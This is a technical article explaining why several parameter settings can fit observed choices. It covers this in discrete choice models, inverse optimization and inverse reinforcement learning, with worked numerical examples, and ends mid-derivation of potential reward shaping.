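# Recovering Preferences from Observed Choices: Why Several Parameter Settings Fit and How to Narrow Them Down

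## What choices reveal about preferences, and what "identifiable" means

Preference inference means working out a person's preferences from the choices they have made. The preferences are expressed as numbers, such as the utility of each option or the weight a person puts on cost relative to speed. Three fields work on this problem, mostly separately. Econometricians estimate utilities from people's choices among a few options, such as a car, a bus or a train. In inverse optimization, operations researchers treat a decision as the solution to an optimization problem and look for objectives that would make it optimal. Machine-learning researchers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to recover a reward from behaviour over many steps.

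All of them have the same problem. Several parameter settings often predict exactly the same choices, and when they do, more careful fitting cannot identify the right one.

An analyst who only wants to predict more of the same behaviour can ignore the fact that several settings fit, but it matters when predicting behaviour under new conditions. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that nobody could estimate the effect of a cut from past sales alone. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Gillingham and colleagues, in 2022, estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what the same owners would do under other taxes. In their calculations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most Danes better off, raised revenue and cut carbon emissions.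 That forecast depends on the recovered preferences, because two settings that predict identical behaviour under the old tax can give different predictions for the new one.

### One traveller, two offers

A traveller can take a slow train or pay more for an express that arrives half an hour earlier. On Monday the express costs 10 euros more, and she takes it. On Tuesday it costs 20 euros more, and she takes the slow train. How much is an hour worth to her?

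Any answer needs a situation, preference parameters and a choice model. The situation here is the fares and travel times on offer. The preference parameters are the unknown numbers that describe what she wants. Here there is only one, the value *v* that she puts on an hour, in euros. The choice model is the assumed rule that turns a situation and a value of *v* into a choice. The simplest rule is that she pays whenever the time saved is worth more to her than the extra fare.

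Half an hour is worth *v*/2. Monday's choice implies that *v*/2 is at least 10, so *v* is at least 20. Tuesday's choice implies that *v*/2 is at most 20, so *v* is at most 40. Her value of time is between 20 and 40 euros an hour, and every value in that range fits both choices perfectly, so they give no reason to prefer the midpoint, 30, over 23 or 37.

The interval depends on both the choices and the rule. If she was half asleep on Tuesday and would have paid on most other days, the upper limit of 40 is unfounded. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of more than two dozen uses of the word "identification" in econometrics, Lewbel (2018) makes the general point that identification always requires a model, even in a purely experimental setting.

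### Equivalent settings and identified sets

Suppose an analyst had unlimited data of the kind available, and so knew the exact probability of every choice in every situation the data cover. The definitions depend on how many parameter settings would still fit those probabilities.

Let θ denote a setting of the parameters and P(θ) the full list of choice probabilities that the model gives under it. Two settings θ and θ′ are observationally equivalent if P(θ) = P(θ′). A parameter is identifiable if it has the same value in any two observationally equivalent settings. The identified set consists of all settings observationally equivalent to the true one.

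In the traveller's case, the possible values of *v* fall into three groups. Below 20 she refuses both offers, between 20 and 40 she takes only the cheaper one, and above 40 she takes both. (At exactly 20 or 40 she is indifferent, and the model needs a rule for ties.) Values in the same group are equivalent. An offer at 15 euros would split the middle group at 30, and in general *n* different prices for the half hour make *n* + 1 groups. So under this rule her value of time is never exactly identifiable from a finite list of prices, although enough well-spread prices make the interval as narrow as needed.

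Econometricians call a parameter point identified when the identified set has a single member, and partially identified or set identified when the data rule out some values but leave several. The set need not be an interval. In one of Lewbel's examples, it is the two roots of a quadratic equation, and no amount of data shows which root is the true value, though knowing the parameter's sign might. In another, an analyst knows the share of household budgets spent on food and wants to know the share spent on clothing. If food takes 30 percent, clothing takes between 0 and 70 percent.

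Chesher and Rosen, whose view Lewbel reports, argue that economic theory rarely supplies enough restrictions to identify a single point, and that much of the literature reaches one through complicated or poorly motivated tricks. They would treat a set as the normal result. Lewbel also gives a milder position, which is to find out which assumptions would yield a point, then drop the least defensible ones and see how far the set grows. The milder position seems the better working habit, since it shows how much each assumption narrows the set. Some questions have an answer even when the parameter is known only to lie within a set. The traveller would pay 8 euros for the half hour at every value from 20 to 40 euros an hour, but whether she would pay 15 depends on where in that range her value lies.

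### Noisy choices and the logit formula

Actual travellers are less consistent than this. The same person will pay for the express one morning and refuse it the next at the same price. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the psychologists Thurstone, in 1927, and Luce, in 1959, formulated models in which choice itself is random. McFadden, an economist, interpreted the randomness differently in the 1970s. In his model, each person picks the option with the highest utility, but the analyst sees only part of that utility, so the choice looks random to the analyst. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden describes a tipping point in the distribution of tastes, set by the options' costs and other attributes, at which people switch from one option to another. Bhattacharya (2025), in *Integrability and identification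 in multinomial choice models*, still calls this random utility model the workhorse of applied research.

If the unseen parts of utility are independent across options and follow a particular distribution (the Gumbel, or type I extreme value, distribution), the probability of choosing option *i* takes the logit form:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\sigma)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\sigma)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the part of the utility of option *i* that the model describes, and σ is the noise scale. As σ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the option with the highest $u_i$ approaches 1, and as σ grows, all options become closer to equally likely. Machine-learning researchers call this formula softmax, and its two-option version is the usual model of how people choose between two AI outputs.

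If three options have utilities 2, 1 and 0 and the noise scale is 1, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Adding 5 to every utility multiplies each exponential, and therefore their sum, by about 148. This factor cancels, so the probabilities don't change. Doubling both the utilities and the noise scale also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two. Doubling only one of them does change behaviour.

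| Utilities | Noise scale | Choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 7, 6, 5 | 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 |

What an analyst can get back becomes clear after taking logarithms:

$$\ln\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = \frac{u_i - u_j}{\sigma}$$

Only utility differences relative to the noise are recoverable. Three utilities and a noise scale make four unknowns, but the three choice probabilities must sum to one, so they provide only two free numbers. The identified set contains every setting with utilities *a* + 2σ, *a* + σ and *a* and noise scale σ, for any number *a* and any positive σ. Analysts usually fix one utility at 0 and the noise scale at 1, which picks one member of the set but adds no information.

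Observed choices can't distinguish someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully. An analyst who sets both people's noise scales to 1 before comparing their utilities is assuming that they choose equally carefully.

Rawat and Rust point out that econometricians attribute the noise in choices to parts of the reward that only the decision maker sees, while IRL researchers assume a direct preference for randomizing. Both explanations give the same formula for choice probabilities, so we cannot tell from choices that follow it which explanation is right.

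The logit form has a drawback. The ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on those two options, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes is implausible when a new option closely resembles an old one, an objection Debreu raised in 1960. Suppose a commuter takes the train half the time and the bus half the time. If the bus company adds a second, identical bus, the formula gives each of the three options a third, so the train loses riders even though the second bus offers nothing new. The utilities estimated with a logit model depend on this pattern of substitution, so if the pattern is wrong, they may not describe anyone's preferences.

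### The traveller again, with noise

Under the logit model, the traveller's two offers become much more informative. Suppose her true value of time is 30 euros an hour, so the half hour is worth 15 euros to her, and her noise scale is 5 euros. At a price of 10 euros, the utility difference relative to noise is (15 − 10)/5 = 1, and she pays on about 73 percent of mornings. At 20 euros, it is −1, and she pays on about 27 percent.

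An analyst who knows both percentages can calculate the noise scale and *v*. The log odds of paying fall from 1 to −1 as the price rises by 10 euros, so the noise scale is 5. Log odds of 1 at a price of 10 euros then imply that the half hour is worth 15 euros, so *v* is 30. The same two prices that earlier narrowed *v* only to an interval from 20 to 40 now give a single value.

Money makes this possible. Utility has no natural unit, but the traveller is trading time against euros, and her value of time is a ratio between the two in which the arbitrary scale of utility cancels out. Lewbel makes the same point about willingness-to-pay studies, where a price in the model determines the correct scaling.

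The other source of the extra precision is the assumed shape of the noise, which is less comfortable to rely on. If the analyst assumes only that the noise is as likely to push her towards paying as away from it, the same choices give only the interval from 20 to 40 euros an hour. Paying more than half the time at 10 euros shows that the half hour is worth more than 10 to her, and paying less than half the time at 20 shows that it is worth less than 20. Assuming a specific shape narrows this interval to a point. Lewbel calls this identification by functional form, and says that it generally depends on relatively strong modelling assumptions.

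### Too few observations, or equivalent settings?

Two problems can leave an analyst unsure of a parameter, and they look much alike in a table of results. One is sampling error, which shrinks as the analyst collects more of the same data. With 100 mornings at each price, the observed percentages will differ from 73 and 27 by a few points, and the estimate of *v* has a 95 percent margin of error of about 3 euros. With 10,000 mornings at each price, the margin falls to about 0.3 euros.

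More observations of the same choices do not resolve equivalence. If the traveller follows the strict rule with no noise, the interval runs from 20 to 40 after two mornings and is the same after 20,000 mornings at the same two prices. Similarly, no number of choices among the three options in the table above can distinguish utilities of 2, 1 and 0 from utilities of 7, 6 and 5.

Economists have long drawn this distinction. In 1915, Philip Wright noticed that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. Better measurement of prices and quantities would not have corrected the mistake. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, named the problem and split inference into two steps, first from the observations to the probability distribution that produced them, and then from that distribution to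 the parameters of behaviour. Sampling error belongs to the first step and equivalence to the second. This is why Lewbel says that the study of identification "logically precedes estimation". If a parameter is not identifiable, no estimator can be relied on to converge to its true value as the data grow.

The same split appears in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), the paper that introduced IRL. They gave two algorithms for when the analyst knows the whole policy (the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state) and a third for when the analyst has seen only a finite number of episodes. The main difficulty in all three was what they called degeneracy, meaning that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of rewards. A reward of zero everywhere is always in that set, since it makes any behaviour optimal. To choose among the rewards,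 they used rules of thumb that favour those under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) credits Russell with pointing out in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

In practice, the two problems can be hard to tell apart from a finite sample. Suppose the noisy traveller meets only one price, 10 euros. Her log odds of paying are 1, which fits a value of time of 30 with a noise scale of 5, 22 with a noise scale of 1, or 40 with a noise scale of 10, so these settings are truly equivalent. If the price instead alternates between 10.00 and 10.10, both numbers are, strictly speaking, identifiable. But her behaviour differs so little between the two prices that the analyst would need roughly 2.5 million mornings at each to bring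 the standard error of the noise scale down to 10 percent.

Econometricians call this weak identification. Lewbel classifies it as a finite-sample problem that disappears once the sample is large enough, and adds that the usual standard errors are unreliable until then. So an analyst cannot conclude from a wide margin of error alone that more of the same data will help. A narrow margin is not much reassurance either if the software computed it for a parameter that was never identifiable.

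### Three causes of equivalence

Lewbel lists six overlapping reasons why equivalent settings arise, several of them specific to markets and regressions. For preferences, it is more useful to sort the cases by what would resolve them.

Sometimes the data cover too few different situations. For example, if the traveller is strictly rational, observing another morning at 10 or 20 euros adds nothing, but observing one at 15 euros halves the interval, whatever she chooses.

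In other cases, the analyst lacks information about the preferences themselves, such as the level of utility in a logit model. Observing choices with new prices or new trains will not show whether the utilities are 2, 1 and 0 or 7, 6 and 5, so an analyst who needs the level has to use a fact from outside the choices. Decisions that unfold over time leave much more ambiguity of this kind, because whole families of rewards, related by what IRL researchers call potential shaping, lead to the same behaviour.

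The remaining cause is too many unknown coefficients. Suppose the express is also the more comfortable train, and the analyst adds a value of comfort, *c*, to the model. The traveller now pays for a bundle of saved time and comfort worth *v*/2 + *c*. Even if the analyst could vary the fare at will and found that she values the bundle at exactly 15 euros, she might value an hour at 30 euros and comfort at nothing, an hour at 20 and comfort at 5, or her time at nothing and comfort at 15. Dropping comfort from the model restores a single answer, but only by assuming that she does not care about it. A fast train with hard seats, if one ran, would let the analyst separate the two values without that assumption.

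Even a small model of repeated decisions can have more unknown rewards than the observed choices can determine. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 unknown rewards, one for each action in each state. But the choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy provides only 20 independent numbers. Rawat and Rust explain that the gap closes if the analyst knows the reward of one action in every state, but they call that assumption "far from innocuous", since a model with a wrong value can still fit the choices perfectly while its estimated rewards are false.

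Whether the extra unknowns matter depends on the purpose. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of fitted travellers' route preferences in Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and 110 million trips. Its developers wanted to recommend better routes, and they improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent without needing every parameter to be identifiable. A transport ministry that wanted to know how much those drivers value an hour of their time would need the relevant parameters to be identifiable.

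## Finding the equivalent settings when people trade off several goals

The traveller's two fares left a range of values for a single number. Most decisions have several parts, such as how much of each food to eat, and the objective behind them has several unknown numbers. Inverse optimization deals with this case. The analyst sees the decision and usually knows the constraints, but not the objective. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) uses the term "inverse-feasible set" for all the parameters that would make the decision optimal. This is also the identified set if the decision maker faces one fixed problem and always gives the same answer.

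The method came from geophysics. Geologists know when an earthquake's tremors reach their stations, but not how long the waves take to cross each part of the ground. If the waves follow the quickest path, the arrival times limit the possible crossing times. According to *Inverse Optimization* (Ahuja and Orlin, 2001), Burton and Toint's work on this problem in the early 1990s drew optimization researchers to the subject.

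### A corner fits a whole cone of costs

Suppose two quantities must satisfy

$$6x_1 + x_2 \ge 0, \qquad x_1 + 6x_2 \ge 0, \qquad x_1 + x_2 \le 1.$$

These limits form a triangle from Dong and Zeng's *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2018). Its corners are O at (0, 0), A at (−0.2, 1.2) and B at (1.2, −0.2). We can think of $x_1$ as spending and $x_2$ as delay, both relative to a standard level, so negative values are savings.

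A decision maker minimizes $c_1x_1 + c_2x_2$ over a triangle with corners O, A and B, where the costs $c_1$ and $c_2$ are unknown, and chooses O. The total at O is zero. The total at A is $-0.2c_1 + 1.2c_2$, so A is no better than O as long as $c_1$ is at most six times $c_2$. Similarly, B is no better as long as $c_2$ is at most six times $c_1$. Because a linear objective always has a minimum at some corner of a triangle, these two comparisons are enough. Costs of (1, 1), (5, 1) and (2, 9) all make O optimal, and so does any positive multiple of them. The compatible costs form an unbounded wedge with its tip at the origin. With more than two costs, the wedge becomes a cone.

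Ahuja and Orlin give the general rule for linear problems. A cost vector makes a decision optimal exactly when it is a sum of the coefficient vectors of the constraints that bind there, each multiplied by a nonnegative number. At O, the binding constraints have coefficients (6, 1) and (1, 6), which are the two edges of the wedge.

To get a single answer, Ahuja and Orlin start from a prior guess and look for the compatible cost vector closest to it. A guess of (3, 1) already lies in the wedge, so it stays unchanged. If the guess is (10, 1) and distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the answer is (10, 1.67), which lies on the edge of the wedge, where O only ties with A. The observed choice of O limits the answer to the wedge, but where it falls within the wedge depends on the guess.

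That is harmless if the analyst is setting the costs rather than estimating them. In one of Ahuja and Orlin's applications, a planner wants tolls that lead drivers, each minimizing their own costs, to spread over the roads in the way that is best overall. Any tolls that produce this pattern would work, so the planner can choose the cheapest. Chan and colleagues distinguish these design problems from estimation problems, where a person already has certain costs in mind and a convenient choice may be wrong.

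Corners are also the normal case. In *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) prove that if a linear problem has a bounded region with flat sides and the costs come from a continuous distribution, the best decision is a single corner with probability one. They study repeated observations, with error, of one person, such as a patient who records daily meals for months. More records help locate the decision. Under squared loss, the paper's bound on the expected error falls tenfold when the number of records rises a hundredfold. But the cone of compatible costs depends only on the corner, so more records don't narrow it.

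Some researchers pick a central member of the cone as their estimate. Ahmadi and colleagues report the whole cone, which seems better for estimation, since being central doesn't make a member more likely to be true. Observing the person under different conditions can narrow the cone, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) explains, provided that people with different costs would make different decisions under those conditions.

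### Efficient decisions and weights

Now suppose that low spending and low delay are two separate goals, and that people differ in how they balance them. A decision is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no feasible decision does better on one goal without doing worse on another. In the triangle, the efficient decisions are those on the edges OA and OB. Along OA, reducing $x_1$ by one unit requires increasing $x_2$ by six, and along OB, reducing $x_2$ by one unit requires increasing $x_1$ by six. From any point inside the triangle, a person could lower both quantities.

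The usual way to model the balance is to weight the goals, with weights summing to one, and minimize the weighted sum. If the goals and the feasible region are convex, every efficient decision is best for some weights, and positive weights always lead to an efficient decision. With weight *w* on $x_1$ and 1 − *w* on $x_2$, the wedge of costs becomes an interval, and O is best for every *w* from 1/7 to 6/7. A is best when *w* is above 6/7, and B is best when it is below 1/7.

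When the weight is exactly 6/7, every point on the edge OA is tied. Someone who chooses a point partway along OA must therefore have a weight of exactly 6/7, while someone who chooses O could have any weight from about 0.14 to 0.86. In the model, two people who choose different points partway along the edge have the same weight and differ only in how they break ties.

The methods so far assume that the goals are known. If the analyst has to infer both the goals and the weights, a single decision provides no evidence about either. *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (2025) points out that one can always explain it by putting all the weight on one goal and choosing that goal to suit the decision. Analysts therefore restrict the form of the goals, for instance to quadratic functions with unknown coefficients, and collect decisions from many people who share the goals but weight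 them differently. Dong (2020), in *Inverse Optimization and Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, gives the example of an analyst who knows that a portfolio manager trades expected return against risk and wants to infer from investment records which returns the manager expects.

### Mistaking different people for one noisy person

Dong and Zeng use the triangle to show what can happen if the analyst ignores differences between people. Suppose the observed decisions are spread evenly over the outer halves of OA and OB. All of them are efficient. An analyst who assumes a single linear objective treats them as noisy copies of one ideal decision and looks for the point with the smallest average squared distance to them.

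That point is the average, (0.375, 0.375), which lies inside the triangle. A linear objective can have its minimum at an interior point only if both of its coefficients are zero, so the analyst concludes that these people have no preference among the points in the triangle.

The obvious repair, requiring the ideal decision to lie on the boundary, recovers the wrong preferences here. The closest boundary point is (0.5, 0.5), in the middle of AB. It is optimal only for costs of (−1, −1) and positive multiples of them, which would mean that the decision maker wants as much spending and delay as possible, whereas everyone in the data wants less of both.

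The example is extreme, because it has two groups at opposite ends and nobody in between. The failure comes from averaging across people who make different trade-offs, which can produce a decision that none of them would take and an inferred objective that describes none of them. Ordinary noise is not the cause, since nobody in the example makes a mistake. If all the decisions had come from the outer half of OA, their average would lie on OA, and the analyst would infer a sensible cost ratio of 6 to 1.

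People sometimes make inefficient decisions, which no positive weights can make optimal. Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, observes that existing methods for problems with whole-number variables learn compromise weights in such cases. Kitaoka instead looks for weights whose best decision beats the observed one in every component. This suits a system meant to recommend something better, but it reveals less about what the person wanted. If someone chose (0.375, 0.375) in the triangle, every weight between 1/7 and 6/7 would qualify, since each leads to O.

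### When other goals explain the same decisions

To allow for different weights, Dong and Zeng fit the whole efficient set to the data. For each candidate setting of the goals, the analyst computes the best decision at each of a grid of trial weights and matches every observed decision to the nearest of these. The analyst then keeps the setting with the smallest average squared distance. The number of trial weights needed grows quickly with the number of goals. By Dong's bound, halving the error from the grid takes about twice as many trial weights with two goals and eight times as many with four.

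Let θ stand for the unknown parameters of the problem and E(θ) for its efficient set. Dong and Zeng call the problem identifiable at θ if no other setting θ′ has an efficient set that contains E(θ). They express this as a distance, which is the largest gap (strictly, the supremum) between a decision in E(θ) and the decision nearest to it in E(θ′). If this distance is zero, θ′ can explain every decision that θ can. The problem is identifiable at θ if the distance is positive for every other θ′.

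The definition requires containment rather than equality because the weights are free. If E(θ) lies inside E(θ′), then θ′ can reproduce any pattern of decisions that θ generates, given a suitable spread of weights across people. This is the same observational equivalence as before, except that the spread of weights is also unknown. The relation may hold in only one direction, since θ′ may also allow decisions that θ can't explain.

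Dong proves that if the problem is identifiable and the decisions contain no errors, the estimate converges to the true setting as the data and the grid grow, under some technical conditions that include strongly convex goals. In practice, the people in the data must also have sufficiently different weights. If their weights are all similar, their decisions cover only part of the efficient set, and another setting can fit the data equally well by matching only that part.

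Some equivalent settings are easy to find. Multiplying a goal by a positive number changes the weights but not which decisions are efficient. For example, if weights sum to 1 and a person puts 0.5 on cost in euros and 0.5 on time in hours, measuring cost in cents changes the weight on cost to about 0.01. Saying that somebody "cares equally" about two goals therefore means little without the units. Listing the goals in a different order also leaves the efficient set unchanged. Both kinds of duplicate can be removed by a normalization, such as fixing one coefficient of each goal and a rule for their order. Equivalent settings that come from mixing the goals together are harder to spot.

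### Two pairs of goals, one set of decisions

Dong and Zeng give an example small enough to solve by hand. People choose $x_1$ and $x_2$, neither of them negative, with $3x_1 - x_2 \le 6$ and $x_2 \le 3$. They want to make two quantities small:

$$f_1 = x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 + 6x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad f_2 = 2x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 12x_1 - 10x_2.$$

A rival analyst believes that they are minimizing a different pair:

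$$g_1 = 7x_1^2 + 11x_2^2 + 18x_1, \qquad g_2 = 12x_1^2 + 6x_2^2 - 72x_1 - 60x_2.$$

(The paper prints $19x_1$ in $g_1$, apparently a misprint, since its solution formula requires $18x_1$.) The two pairs are related by $g_1 = 5f_1 + f_2$ and $g_2 = 6f_2$, although they look unrelated.

Take a person with weight *w* on $f_1$. The weighted sum of her goals is

$$(2-w)x_1^2 + (18w-12)x_1 + (1+w)x_2^2 + (12w-10)x_2.$$

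The two variables appear in separate terms, so each has its own minimum. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$x_1 = \frac{6-9w}{2-w}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{5-6w}{1+w}.$$

If a formula gives a negative number, the best feasible value is 0. If the formula for $x_2$ gives a number above 3, the best feasible value is 3. The remaining constraint never changes the result. At *w* = 0.5, the formulas give $x_1 = 1.5/1.5 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2/1.5 = 4/3$.

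For the other pair, let *v* be the weight on $g_1$. Substituting the definitions gives

$$v g_1 + (1-v) g_2 = 5v f_1 + (6-5v) f_2.$$

The coefficients on the right add up to 6, so this is six times a weighted sum of the original goals, with weight 5*v*/6 on $f_1$. A person with weight *w* on $f_1$ therefore behaves exactly like a person with weight *v* = 6*w*/5 on $g_1$.

| Weight on $f_1$ | Weight on $g_1$ | Decision |
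|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (3, 3) |
| 2/9 | 4/15 | (2.25, 3) |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | (1, 4/3) |
| 2/3 | 0.8 | (0, 0.6) |
| 5/6 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 0.9 | none | (0, 0) |
| 1 | none | (0, 0) |

The weight on $g_1$ reaches its maximum of 1 when the weight on $f_1$ is only 5/6. Without the constraints, the second pair would therefore miss part of the efficient set, and the choice of a person whose weight on $f_1$ was above 5/6 would rule that pair out. With the constraints, both variables are already zero at *w* = 5/6. For higher weights the formulas give negative values for both, so all of these people choose (0, 0), which the second pair can also explain. The two efficient sets are identical, so we cannot distinguish the pairs using decisions from this region, however many we observe.

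This holds only because of the constraints. If negative values were possible, the efficient set for the first pair of goals would continue to (−3, −0.5), while the second pair's would stop at about (−1.29, 0). The second set would then lie strictly inside the first, so data from people with the second pair could never rule out the first, although the reverse would be possible.

Many pairs besides the second give the same efficient set. We can keep $f_2$ as one goal and replace $f_1$ with any mixture of the two in which the share of $f_1$ is from 5/6 to 1. Fixing the units does not eliminate these alternatives, because they differ in more than scale. Dong and Zeng devised a numerical test for problems too large to work through by hand.

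### Recovering each person's weights

Dong and Zeng add a condition called bijectivity for analysts who also want to know how each person in the data balances their goals. It requires that every efficient decision be best for some weights, that almost all weights have a single best decision, and that different weights lead to different decisions. The triangle fails this condition badly because everyone with a weight between 1/7 and 6/7 chooses O.

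In the quadratic example, the first pair of goals fails the condition because all weights from 5/6 to 1 lead to (0, 0), while the second pair satisfies it because each weight on $g_1$ leads to a different decision. An analyst who assumed the second pair could therefore infer an exact weight for every person and see no sign that the goals might be wrong. The person at (1, 4/3) would get a weight of 0.6 and appear to care more about the first goal than the second, although under the first pair she weights her goals equally. Bijectivity lets the analyst recover the weights if the goals are right, but it doesn't establish that they are right. Independent knowledge of this person's weights could settle which pair to use.

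For some purposes, it doesn't matter which account is right. The two accounts give this person different goals and weights, but the sums they have her minimize differ only by a constant factor of six, so both predict the same choice under any new constraints. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) similarly notes that when conditions have changed since a decision was made, several objectives that fit the original decision may still give the same measure of how far it now falls short of the best one.

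Suppose weights on $f_1$ are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that a sixth of the population chooses (0, 0). Under the second pair, this is possible only if all of these people put their entire weight on $g_1$. An analyst might find that implausible, but the choices don't rule it out. If the lower limits on $x_1$ and $x_2$ were removed, the whole group would move to about (−1.29, 0) under the second pair, but would spread out along a curve from there to (−3, −0.5) under the first.

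## Finding the equivalent rewards when decisions unfold over time

The traveller's choice of train on Monday did not affect her fares on Tuesday, but many decisions change what is possible later. A bus company that replaces an engine pays now to have fewer breakdowns next year, and a student who stays at school gives up wages now for a better job later. Such choices depend on both what people get now and where the choice leads, and an observer sees only the combined effect. Cao and colleagues call separating the two the fundamental challenge of IRL.

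### Markov decision processes

The usual model of such problems is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward that arrives $t$ periods from now is multiplied by $\beta^t$. With $\beta = 0.9$, a reward of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 today, and a reward of 1 in every period from today onwards is worth 10.

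A policy π gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. In the ordinary problem, the agent knows the reward and looks for the policy that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. IRL starts from the policy and looks for the reward. The analyst usually takes everything else as known, including the discount factor, and assumes that the agent has correct beliefs about the transition probabilities. The policy itself can be estimated from observed behavior. Cao and colleagues point out that if every action keeps recurring in every state, the observed frequencies converge to both the policy and the transition probabilities as the record grows.

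Let $V(s)$ be the value of being in state *s* and following the best policy from then on. The long-run value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

An agent that never errs takes the action with the highest *Q*, so its $V(s)$ is simply the largest *Q* in that state. Unless there are ties, it does the same thing every time it returns to a state. People in the same observed state often do different things, however, and Rawat and Rust note that a model without noise cannot account for this. The remedy is the logit formula, with long-run values in place of utilities:

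$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{b}\exp(Q(s,b)/\sigma)}, \qquad V(s) = \sigma \ln \sum_{b} \exp(Q(s,b)/\sigma)$$

The second formula and the definition of *Q* together give the soft Bellman equation. It replaces the largest *Q* with a smooth approximation that is higher. With two equally good actions and a noise scale of 1, for example, the approximation is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. The difference disappears as the noise scale approaches zero.

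### Private shocks and entropy bonuses

Econometricians and machine-learning researchers derived these equations from different stories about the agent.

In the econometric interpretation, which goes back to Rust's 1987 work, the agent sees a private shock to the reward of each action just before choosing. The shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and, given the current state and action, are independent of later shocks. The agent chooses the action with the largest sum of *Q* and the shock. For Gumbel shocks, the logit formula gives the probability of choosing each action, and the expression for $V(s)$ gives the expected value of the largest sum.

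In the machine-learning story, there are no shocks. The agent chooses the probabilities $q_a$ of its actions directly, and it receives a bonus for spreading them out, equal to σ times their entropy, $-\sum_a q_a \ln q_a$. In each state it therefore maximizes

$$\sum_a q_a\,Q(s,a) - \sigma \sum_a q_a \ln q_a.$$

At the maximum, $Q(s,a) - \sigma \ln q_a$ is the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. So $q_a$ is proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$, which is the logit formula again. This shared value is $V(s)$, because the probabilities sum to one.

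Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, goes through both derivations and proves that the same reward and discount factor give the same policy in both models, and so the same distribution of everything the analyst can observe. The entropy bonus corresponds to the average shock of the chosen action in the econometric model. An agent with private shocks takes an unattractive action only when that action's shock is large. When it takes action *a*, that action's shock averages $-\sigma \ln \pi(a|s)$, and averaging this over the actions the agent takes gives exactly the entropy bonus.

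Rawat and Rust find the econometric story more natural, since it's unclear why anybody should care about the entropy of their own policy. They also mention a third story, due to Matějka and McKay, in which entropy measures the effort of learning about the options, but that derivation covers only one-off choices.

### Two rooms

Suppose an agent lives in two rooms, A and B. In each period it can stay or move to the other room, and moving always works. It earns a reward of 1 if it begins the period in B and 0 if it begins in A, whichever action it takes. The discount factor is 0.9 and the noise scale is 1.

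The agent can reach the same two rooms from either room, so the values of B and A differ only by the difference in current reward, and V(B) − V(A) = 1. Being in B rather than A next period is therefore worth 0.9 today. In A, moving has an advantage of 0.9 over staying, so the agent moves with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.9})$, or about 0.711. In B, staying has the same advantage over moving, so the agent stays with the same probability.

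To find the levels, we can write the soft Bellman equation for room A as $V(A) = 0.9\,V(A) + \ln(1 + e^{0.9})$. This gives V(A) = 12.41 and V(B) = 13.41. Of the 12.41, the agent expects 6.40 from time spent in B. The other 6.01 comes from the private shocks, or from the entropy bonus if we interpret the model that way.

### Choices reveal differences in long-run value

Now suppose that an analyst knows the probabilities of 0.711 but not the rewards. Taking logarithms of the logit formula gives

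$$\sigma \ln \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b).$$

This is the formula from the one-off choice between three options, with long-run values instead of utilities. The agent's choices in A show that moving is worth 0.9 more than staying, and its choices in B show that staying is worth 0.9 more than moving. But the agent never chooses between an action in A and an action in B, so its choices don't show how the long-run values in one room compare with those in the other.

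In a one-off choice, the level of utility was a single arbitrary number. When decisions unfold over time, each state has its own arbitrary level, and the analyst cannot ignore these levels because the value of a state affects the long-run value of every action that leads to it. If the analyst lowers the value of state B by 10, moving there becomes less attractive, and the predicted behaviour changes unless the rewards change to compensate.

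Potential shaping is the change that compensates exactly. For any function *h* that assigns a number to each state, define a new reward

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,h(s') - h(s).$$

To see that behaviour stays the same, try $V(s) - h(s)$ as the value function for the new reward. The new long-run value of an action is then

$$\begin{aligned} Q_h(s,a) &= r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathrm{E}[h(s')] - h(s) + \beta\,\mathrm{E}[V(s') - h(s')] \\ &= r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathrm{E}[V(s')] - h(s) \\ &= Q(s,a) - h(s), \end{aligned}$$

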